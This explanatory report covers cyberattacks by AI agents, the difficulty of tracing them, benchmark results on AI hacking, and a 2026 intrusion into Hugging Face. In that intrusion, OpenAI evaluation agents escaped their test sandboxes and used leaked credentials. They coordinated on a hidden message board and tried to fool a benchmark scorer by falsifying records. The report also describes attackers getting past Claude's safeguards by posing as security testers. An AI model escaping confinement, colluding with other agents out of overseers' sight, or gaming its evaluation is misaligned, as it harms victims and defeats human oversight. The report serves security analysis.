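# Cyberattacks carried out by AI agents, and the difficulty of tracing them

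## What an AI agent, an intrusion, a sandbox and attribution are

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, announced that an intruder had got into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" that had carried out "many thousands of individual actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". According to a later Hugging Face summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had given them a test of hacking skill.

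An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and then chooses the next action. The framework, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An action is one recorded step, such as a command or a request to a website. Short-lived sandboxes are computing environments that a program creates for a task and deletes afterwards, and "swarm" means that the agents used a great many of them. "Autonomous" means that no person was making decisions along the way.

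Investigators of an ordinary break-in look for the computer the attacker used, and then for the person who was using it. Both steps are harder in an attack like the one at Hugging Face, because the computers may be gone within minutes and an AI agent, rather than a person, was operating them.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into text. It cannot open a file or contact another computer, so somebody has to write a harness that does these things when the model asks. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

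1. The harness puts together a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains the user's task, some standing instructions, a description of the agent's surroundings and a list of tools the model may ask for. Codex's tools include one that runs commands, one that updates a plan and one that searches the web.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
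3. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and responds again. The loop stops when it produces a final answer in place of another request.

One instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of rounds. The model does not retain earlier rounds, so Codex sends it the history again each time. When the history gets too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

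The history is probably an investigator's best record of what an agent was trying to do, but whoever runs the harness holds it, and the victim sees only what the commands did to its own machines. If the attacker rents the model, a copy also passes through the servers of the model provider, the company that runs the model for its customers. Providers do not always keep that copy. According to Bolin, OpenAI stores no data for customers who have opted into what it calls Zero Data Retention.

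The same loop that fixes a bug in a program can also look for a way into a network. When a command fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt like any other output, and the model tries something else. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, but that together the actions opened a path. Human attackers also work by trial and error, but they are far slower and leave fewer records for others to read afterwards.

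### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer system and whatever the intruder does there. Existing terms have so far been enough to describe intrusions by agents. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the Hugging Face case from the security monitoring service SANS Internet Storm Center, found that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

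Security teams usually take their terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behavior that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. It lists fifteen goals an attacker may have. Five of them give the outline of a typical intrusion:

- Entry: the attacker gets a first foothold in an organization's network.
- Wider privileges: the attacker gains permissions beyond those that came with the foothold.
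- Credential theft: the attacker collects passwords, keys or tokens, which prove a person's or a program's identity to a computer system.
- Lateral movement: the attacker goes from one compromised machine to others in the same organization.
- Removal of data: the attacker copies information out of the network.

Throughout, the attacker needs a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machines, known as command and control. Two other entries in the catalogue, stealth and damage to the defenders' security tools, bear directly on tracing. Stealth means passing for normal activity, while damaging the tools leaves defenders unable to see what is happening or trust what they see.

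The list sorts actions by purpose, and real attackers return to earlier steps. For example, a stolen key may give them another way in, after which they have to gain privileges again. Still, the Hugging Face intrusion followed the outline fairly closely. The agents came in through the system that processes datasets, gained wider access, took credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They also reached a limited set of internal datasets.

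### Two meanings of sandbox

The word "sandbox" causes real confusion in accounts of these attacks, because writers use it for a cage and for a rented room.

The older sense of "sandbox" is confinement. The *Sandbox* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from any resource it isn't authorized to use. In AI, a test sandbox is an isolated environment meant to confine an agent while its developer trains or evaluates it. How well it confines the agent depends on what it covers. In Codex, for instance, the sandbox applies to the harness's own command-running tool, but tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

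Cloud companies sell sandboxes by the minute to developers who want somewhere safe to run code that a model has just written. According to Modal's documentation, *Sandboxes*, a sandbox on its service can run for up to five minutes by default, and customers can raise that limit to as much as 24 hours. A sandbox also ends when its program finishes, when the customer shuts it down or, if the customer has chosen this option, after a period of inactivity. After that, nobody can run a command inside it. A customer who needs to keep the files for longer has to save a snapshot and load it into a new sandbox.

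A customer can quickly rent one sandbox or thousands. Modal's *Code Sandbox for AI* advertises more than 50,000 sessions at once with no advance reservation, and Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* offers AI agents sandboxes that are ready for commands almost instantly. These are ordinary services with ordinary customers. Programmers find sandboxes useful because they are cheap, isolated and gone when the job is done, but the same features make an investigator's work harder.

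A single product can be a sandbox in both senses, since rented sandboxes also isolate the code inside them. After an attack, investigators want to know how the agent got out of a test sandbox, or what evidence disappeared when a short-lived one closed. The Hugging Face case raises both questions, because the agents began inside an OpenAI evaluation and then worked through disposable environments.

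### Logs and indicators of compromise

When a machine no longer exists, investigators depend on logs from other machines. NIST defines a log as a record of the events within an organization's systems and networks. Each entry usually gives a time, an event and some identity, such as the account that signed in or the address a request came from. Hugging Face's log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events.

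From logs, investigators extract indicators of compromise. NIST's *Indicator of Compromise* entry covers any technical trace suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or already past. The traces differ a good deal in how long they stay useful. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, rank them by how much trouble an attacker would have in changing them:

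- At the bottom are file hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's exact contents. They are very precise, and a trivial edit to the file is enough to defeat them.
- Network addresses and domain names come next. An attacker can replace these too, with somewhat more effort.
- Higher up are the side effects of an attack on machines and networks, such as a regular rhythm in the traffic that malicious software sends.
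- At the top are the attacker's tools and working methods, which take the most effort to identify and are the most painful to change.

Defenders have far more fragile indicators than durable ones. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open exchange for threat information, contained about 5.4 million addresses of the most common type, about as many hashes of one standard kind, and only 631 profiles of attacker groups. An address that belonged to a five-minute sandbox is about as fragile as indicators get. It may still be useful, because it can lead to the company that rented out the sandbox, which may have its own records.

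All of this requires that someone recorded the activity and that the record still exists. Paine and colleagues point out that defenders can discover an indicator only if they can extract it from the system where the activity took place.

### Three grades of autonomy

The term "AI cyberattack" covers everything from a faked voice on a phone call to the events at Hugging Face. Three grades, based on who makes the decisions, help distinguish these attacks.

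In an assisted attack, people use AI to help but carry out the attack themselves. In January 2024, for example, fraudsters used an AI-generated deepfake video call to defraud the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong.

In a semi-autonomous attack, agents act and people make the key decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one against roughly thirty organizations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers chose the targets and built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

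In an autonomous attack, agents act without a person making decisions along the way, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Before that intrusion, the International AI Safety Report had said, as TechInformed noted, that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported".

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than their labels suggest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes six levels for security software, based largely on which jobs the software does: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and repairing them. In mid-2025 the paper described its top level, full autonomy, as "aspirational". A system's level also depends on more than its model. Codex's harness has a setting for when the agent must ask its user before running a command, so the same model can work under close supervision or very little.

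A victim also cannot determine the grade from its logs alone. Commands arriving several times a second suggest that no person typed them, but someone may still have approved the plan an hour earlier. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public catalogue of 289 reported attacks as of November 17, 2026, therefore separately rates how much of an attack the AI ran and how strong the evidence is that AI took part. It marks a case as confirmed only if someone with direct knowledge, such as the model provider, the victim or the main investigator, has said that AI took part and has evidence of it.

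### Three levels of attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what is responsible for an attack. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Herbert Lin distinguishes three answers that people tend to confuse. He illustrates them with an invented case in which someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco.

- The machine: the attack traffic came from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it.
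- The operator: George, at a keyboard in Greece, had taken over Karen's computer and used it to reach San Francisco.
- The responsible party: this is whoever George was acting for, and it might be George alone.

Investigators can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the next. An address can lead them to George's computer without showing that George was using it. Even if he was, it may be unclear who is responsible, because he is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and that choosing among them takes legal and political judgment as well as technical evidence.

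Lin wrote in 2016 with human intruders in mind, but the scheme extends fairly easily to agents. Lin's operator is the person who pressed the keys "or otherwise" set the intrusion in motion, which includes someone who starts an agent and walks away. At Hugging Face, the machines included the short-lived sandboxes, the operators were the people at OpenAI who launched the evaluation, and the responsible party, in the plainest sense, was OpenAI. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI only learned that it was behind the attack when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

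Agents add a question that George's case lacks, which is what model did the work. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face could not say whether the agents ran on a provider's model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use. The difference matters to investigators because a provider may hold a record of every request the agents made and the account charged for them, while an open-weight model run on the attacker's own machines leaves no such outside record.

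## How much of an intrusion AI agents carry out themselves

Since mid-2025, security companies have described several deliberate attacks in enough detail to show how people and agents divided the work. In the earliest attack, people directed an AI model throughout. In the latest, which Google described in November 2026, agents found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and broke in without anyone approving any of it. The Hugging Face intrusion was also autonomous, but OpenAI had not set out to attack anyone.

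A person still had to start each of the deliberate attacks. How much people did after that varied widely, even among attacks on the same country in the same year.

### Attacks that people directed

In autumn 2026 the security company Trend Micro analyzed the servers behind three separate attacks on organizations in Japan. The servers held target lists, results and command histories, so the researchers could see how the attackers worked as well as what the victims noticed. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) grades one attack as "AI-driven", one as "AI-assisted" and one as involving only limited help from AI. ARTEX is an autonomous hacking tool that other investigators had found in attacks on Japanese companies and South Korean banks.

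The attacker who used AI least, an experienced operator, had it help write tools and scripts. This operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In the AI-assisted case, people led a 24-day campaign in August and September and used a language model to speed up their planning and tool-making. In one intrusion, they took land records, email data and Windows credentials from a mapping server that still had its default login, which can be guessed without AI.

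AI did a little more in the extortion case that Anthropic made public in August 2025, where the attacker used it in the intrusions themselves. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", the practice of writing software by telling an AI what one wants. The attacker got into internal networks through compromised remote-access connections. From then on, in Anthropic's words, people were "very much in the loop directing operations". Anthropic had identified that activity in June 2025, and by mid-September it was watching a campaign in which people did far less.

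### The espionage campaign of 2025

The September campaign was the semi-autonomous one against roughly thirty organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its full report sets out who did what at each stage:

- People picked the targets. They also got past Claude's training against such work by passing it off as defensive security testing.
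- Claude surveyed the targets' networks, several at a time, and looked for weaknesses with almost no guidance.
- Claude wrote and tested the code for breaking in. A person then reviewed its findings and approved the attack.
- Once inside, Claude collected credentials, worked out what each one opened and moved between systems. People reviewed the credentials and authorized access to the most sensitive systems.
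- Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. People decided what to take.
- Claude kept notes throughout, which let the operators resume after interruptions and hand work to one another.

The times in the report show the division of work more clearly than the list does. For one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. For one database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

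Anthropic based its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day. The percentage measures share of labor, so a person's five-minute decision about whether to break in barely affects it, even though that decision is the most important one. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so its estimate may miss work that the attackers did by hand or with other models.

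Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented publicly available information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller for tasks whose results an agent can easily test. An agent can find out whether a password works by trying it, but it has no such simple test for whether a document is valuable.

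The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, and the code they wrote themselves connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic concluded that groups with less skill and money could soon run similar campaigns.

### Agents that took over after the break-in

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes a much smaller attack, on one organization, which the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intruder used a known flaw to enter a machine reachable from the internet and found two cloud credentials there. These gave access to a key for a second machine, through which the intruder copied the structure and contents of an internal database in under two minutes.

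Clark attributes only the later part of the intrusion to an agent, arguing that something was using the results of one command to write the next. Clark's first evidence is that the intruder asked for specific tables in a database that nothing on the machine identified. Clark reads this as a guess from general knowledge of similar applications, and a partly wrong one, since one of the table names does not belong to the application that the others suggest. However, the intruder had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds before it requested that one, so it may have read the name there. Both explanations suggest an agent reacting to what it found, although Clark acknowledges that an elaborate script could also pass results from one step to the next.

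Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the published timeline runs for about 69 minutes, from the first connection to the last database command. This includes a 48-minute gap between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. A person may have done this, in which case the intrusion was less autonomous than its fast final stage makes it look.

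*GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a larger case. A suspected criminal group broke into one organization's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials belonging to others. Planning the operation, building the software and running it took less than six hours in total. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker supplied a programming chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The agents then managed the search for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose, without anyone intervening.

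The press accounts differ on whether the attacker or the AI agents made the first break-in. ITPro's opening sentence says the agents did. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker broke in first and put the agents together afterwards. SiliconANGLE's version fits better with the rest of ITPro's article, which says the attacker compromised the cloud systems in order to deploy the agents there.

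The six hours included building the harness. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had to develop their own harness before they could begin. If a chatbot can build one in an afternoon, that step is no longer much of a barrier to attackers.

### Systems that run the whole attack

The "AI-driven" attack in Trend Micro's comparison used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points). The attacker had no such permission. The tool divided the work among 44 agents and covered every stage from first surveying a target to extracting data and writing a report.

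In a short period in October 2026, the system targeted at least 19 identifiable organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News quotes Trend Micro as saying they "were subjected to validation activity", which means the agents tested whether weaknesses were real but did not necessarily break into all 19. Each organization had a report in the same format with an index of evidence, which suggests a standardized process more than a series of individual operations.

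The tool's 44 agents show how finely it divides the work, but they are little evidence of autonomy. One agent could do all the same jobs in turn, and 44 agents could each stop to ask permission. Trend Micro does not know which models the attacker used. The published account does not make clear whether a person approved any of the steps, so the case could be either semi-autonomous or autonomous.

In all three Japanese cases, the attackers mostly entered through old, exposed systems and poor settings, as Paganini (2026) also concludes in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*. Trend Micro's researchers wrote that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

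The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a more ambitious system, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out what flaw each one fixed, and attacked organizations that had not yet installed the update. It ran continuously, and no person took part at any stage of an intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

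People had still built or assembled exploit_agent, and someone had to give it access to AI models by entering keys. One of its files included a note on where to enter them. The system could then go from a published update to a break-in by itself. Otto describes such tools as trading stealth for speed, so they leave plenty of traces. One of the attackers' other scripts deleted rival intruders' tools.

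Google has also seen attackers use two open-source systems of this type, CAIRN and PentAGI, to target an American aerospace organization and organizations across Asia. Its analysts think such campaigns are highly likely to continue, because the systems are easy to obtain and can attack many targets.

### The competing claims to be first

Several of these companies announced that they had seen something for the first time. Most of these claims are about different things, so they contradict one another less than they seem to.

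| Who made the claim | What was new | What the claim leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A documented large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention" | People chose the targets and approved the main steps |
| Google, May 2026 | An exploit for a previously unknown flaw that researchers believed AI had produced | People could still run the attack |
| Clark at Sysdig, May 2026 | The first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig's own team had captured | Other companies may have seen earlier ones, and the agent took over only after entry |
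| Google, November 2026 | Attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop | Accidental attacks by agents may have come earlier |

Anthropic's claim depends on the word "substantial", since people still made the key decisions. Its full report also claims that this was the first documented case of agents getting into confirmed high-value targets to collect intelligence, a claim more about the victims than the degree of autonomy.

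The claim from May 2026 concerns only one part of an attack, the exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a flaw to gain access. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covered attackers' use of AI to exploit vulnerabilities, and ITPro reported that Google's researchers thought they had found the first zero-day exploit made by AI. That is an important change in who can make exploits, but such an exploit is just as useful to a human intruder as to an AI agent. Clark's claim is the most modest of the four because it covers only what Sysdig's own team had captured.

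Google's November claim is the hardest to assess. Otto's article gives it in two forms. The broad form is that this was the first cyberattack AI ran from end to end, but the Hugging Face intrusion, four months earlier, is an obvious counterexample. The narrower form, which Otto quotes from Google, is that attackers had for the first time automated both finding and exploiting flaws, with no person involved. Google was writing about "threat actors", meaning people who intend harm, so the Hugging Face intrusion does not contradict this version, because OpenAI was running a test. The narrower claim may still be wrong, because companies can only compare the attacks they know about.

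Evidence in Google's short public summary, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), supports the view that criminals can now run an attack unattended. The other cases suggest that many attackers still don't do this, or at least not from start to finish.

### What agents can do in tests

Reported attacks don't reliably show what agents can do. Attackers may be using old models, victims may not notice the most skillful intrusions, and many victims are so poorly protected that attacking them doesn't test an agent's ability. Researchers can control these factors in a laboratory.

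*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests one of the most difficult parts of an intrusion, turning a flaw into control of a program. It uses 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each one, an agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which may do no more than crash the program. To prove it has gained control, the agent must fetch a secret value it could not otherwise reach. A second AI system then checks that the agent used the flaw it was given.

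With two hours per task and the software's usual protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with standard protections switched on, which stopped most of the exploits. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on three, while the other models succeeded on none.

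These scores exclude cases in which an agent captured the secret value through a flaw other than the assigned one, which Mythos Preview did 69 times and GPT-5.5 did 90 times. The benchmark counts these as failures, although they would still be useful to an attacker. Usually the agent had found a better flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In a few cases it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another.

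Wang and colleagues switched off the companies' safety filters for the tests to measure the models' ability. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits when given the default instructions. The results are therefore closer to what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards than to what any customer could do.

An intrusion also requires an agent to combine many steps. By spring 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found that Mythos Preview could solve 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. AISI noted that these puzzles test single skills, while a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks. It therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for agents to attack.

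The Last Ones is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with a foothold inside, so these results don't show whether an agent could compromise the network of a company that was trying to keep it out.

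AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protection, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI again tested the models with their safeguards disabled. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

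A model first completed the weakly defended range in April 2026, and by the start of December models were reliably solving a network with better security and no planted way in. AISI had earlier tried to measure the pace of progress by estimating how long its test tasks would take a human expert. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend by so much that AISI didn't have long enough tasks to measure them properly.

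A test network differs from a working company, where staff may spot an intruder and shut it out halfway through. But most of the attackers in the reported cases needed far less skill than Zero Energy requires. They got in through weaknesses that had been public for some time, or through passwords nobody had changed. This suggests that attackers have not yet made full use of what the best models can do.

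### Why attackers can afford to fail

Most attempts by agents fail, both in tests and in real attacks. Even the best model in ExploitGym failed on more than four in five tasks. After the makers of a widely used web programming language fixed two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated. An attacker with agents can tolerate a failure rate that would be ruinous for a human team, because the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so cheap attempts can make up for frequent failures.

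ExploitGym reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks, or about 13 percent, at an average cost of $34.55 per task. That comes to roughly $260 per working exploit, including the cost of the failures. GPT-5.4 cost less per attempt, at $25.43, but it succeeded less than half as often, so each working exploit cost more, about $420. These figures are for software with its protections switched off, and exploits against protected software would cost considerably more.

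The attacker may also not care which organization is breached. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of breaching any one organization. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent across 100 organizations and 95 percent across 300. A skilled person who needed a day for each attempt would spend more than a working year on 300, but a system such as CyberStrikeAI can work on many at once.

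Retries also help within a single intrusion, which is a large part of why the agent loop suits hacking. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, and gets one try per step, will complete a 32-step attack only about 19 percent of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 92 percent.

The arithmetic overstates the chance of success when failures have a common cause. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, however many times an agent tries. A weak model can also stop producing new approaches. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours and showed no clear sign of leveling off.

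AISI has found something similar on its test networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at different computing budgets. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so multiplying the budget by a given factor gave the same improvement each time. The researchers saw no plateau. Each further improvement costs more than the last, but an attacker with enough money can keep paying for more.

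This work often costs little. In a separate exercise, AISI used models to look for weaknesses in a computing system with many users. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers said a routine review would probably not have found it. Finding it cost under £150 in model fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

Clark argues that the Sysdig attack marks a change in "cost, not capability". Someone who writes a script for each target has to do skilled work for each one, while an agent can improvise, so attacking more targets only takes a larger budget for running the model. This seems right for the kind of attack Sysdig saw, which a good human hacker could have carried out years ago. It is less convincing for 2026 as a whole, because what looks like a change in capability occurred between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never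 solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every run it finished.

Failed attempts are risky for attackers because each one can leave a trace. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign made so many requests for so long that Anthropic eventually noticed and banned the accounts. False successes also take up human time if an attacker has to check every credential that an agent reports stealing, so retries are most useful where software can check whether an attempt succeeded.

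Some attackers don't pay for the computing they use. In the human-led campaign that Trend Micro analyzed, the operators targeted companies' AI systems to run models cheaply. ITPro reports that in April 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, found an attacker using hijacked cloud accounts to rent powerful chips for AI work at the victim's expense.

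## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Most public knowledge of attacks by AI agents comes from one side, usually a security company that saw part of the activity. But the victim, the company that ran the agents, and outsiders who read the agents' written reasoning have all published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on July 27, 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. For the METR report, two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices.

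The three accounts broadly agree on what happened and differ over what the agents were after. All times below are in UTC.

### An evaluation with the safeguards off

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, to measure its models' hacking skill. Two of these models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributed about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the research model.

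OpenAI switched off its usual safety filters to find out the most its models could do, as ExploitGym's makers did in their own tests. It uses the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The evaluation also lacked the instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, and the second model that can review their riskier actions in advance.

That left confinement as the main protection. Each agent worked in its own test sandbox, with no direct access to the internet. But programmers often need packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, so OpenAI let the agents install them from an internal package server. All the agents shared this server, and it could fetch material from the internet for them.

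The case for switching off the filters is fairly strong, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring software that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff. It estimates that this software would have called in its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring that only watches the agents would not have lowered their scores. OpenAI also found in later experiments that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI produced both figures itself, already knowing what to look for.

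### The warning signs from May to July

The problems began with tasks that agents had no proper way to complete. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to break into the package server to get to the internet. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent was missing a file for its task and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that came across such notes the next day began writing their own. They could do this without exploiting any flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the server.

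OpenAI calls the result an "emergent 'message board'". By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents going online without permission.

Two months earlier, on May 13, an agent with permitted internet access searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file, using a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. On May 26, agents used six more exposed credentials, created a repository on the site and set up an application there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that these incidents led to the July intrusion. But in both months, agents concluded that Hugging Face was a likely place to find material about their tasks.

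OpenAI began training the persistent research model on June 11, according to Willison's timeline, and the model could read what earlier ones had left on the package server. Training also rewarded some unwanted behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program but exploited a flaw to copy the original, and was rewarded for completing the task. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings without authorization increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

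On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the package server. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

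OpenAI has not explained that advice in detail. One plausible reason is that signs of hacking look normal during a test of hacking. If a conventional intruder had scanned a network and taken over a server, it would have been an emergency, but here responders could identify the source as one of the company's own experiments.

The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the package server on July 4. An investigation found that someone or something had taken over the server as an administrator. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, installed a rebuilt server and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Responders had noticed the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI therefore fixed the flaw without addressing the agents' behavior, and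 it let the cyber evaluations resume on July 7.

The company later wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. Responding faster to the June 27 alert would have required less hindsight, because by then the responders knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating and moving through the network.

### How isolated agents came to work together

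The new ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. METR's records of them begin at about 21:00 on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the public internet again through the rebuilt package server.

OpenAI had erased the old messages, so the agents had to discover one another again. The server kept traces of what each agent fetched, and some agents noticed that others were working in parallel. On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that the flaw in its task could not be exploited and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

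Agents given impossible tasks drove much of this. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its flaws cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join when they were allowed to reason more.

The agents soon found a way to work out the secret value that ExploitGym uses as proof of success, for any task, without exploiting anything. They did not submit it right away because they had read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the assigned flaw. They expected this check to examine the record of their actions and reject the answer, so they spent the following days trying to get past it. According to METR, OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have had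 full marks within hours.

The agents became surprisingly organized. One with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents announced who was in charge of a piece of shared equipment, asked one another to wait, and vetoed some proposals. This coordination did not always work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

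Some agents also risked their own tasks to get information for the other agents. Those with little budget left volunteered for experiments that might crash them, sometimes under pressure from other agents. One set of experiments aimed to falsify the record that the agents thought the scorer would read. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the records it examined, and all of these entries were small tests.

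METR thinks the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also notes that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. OpenAI believes the agents picked up the habit of collaborating in training, where models had an approved tool for working together and learned that doing so helped.

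### Out of the test sandbox and into a rented one

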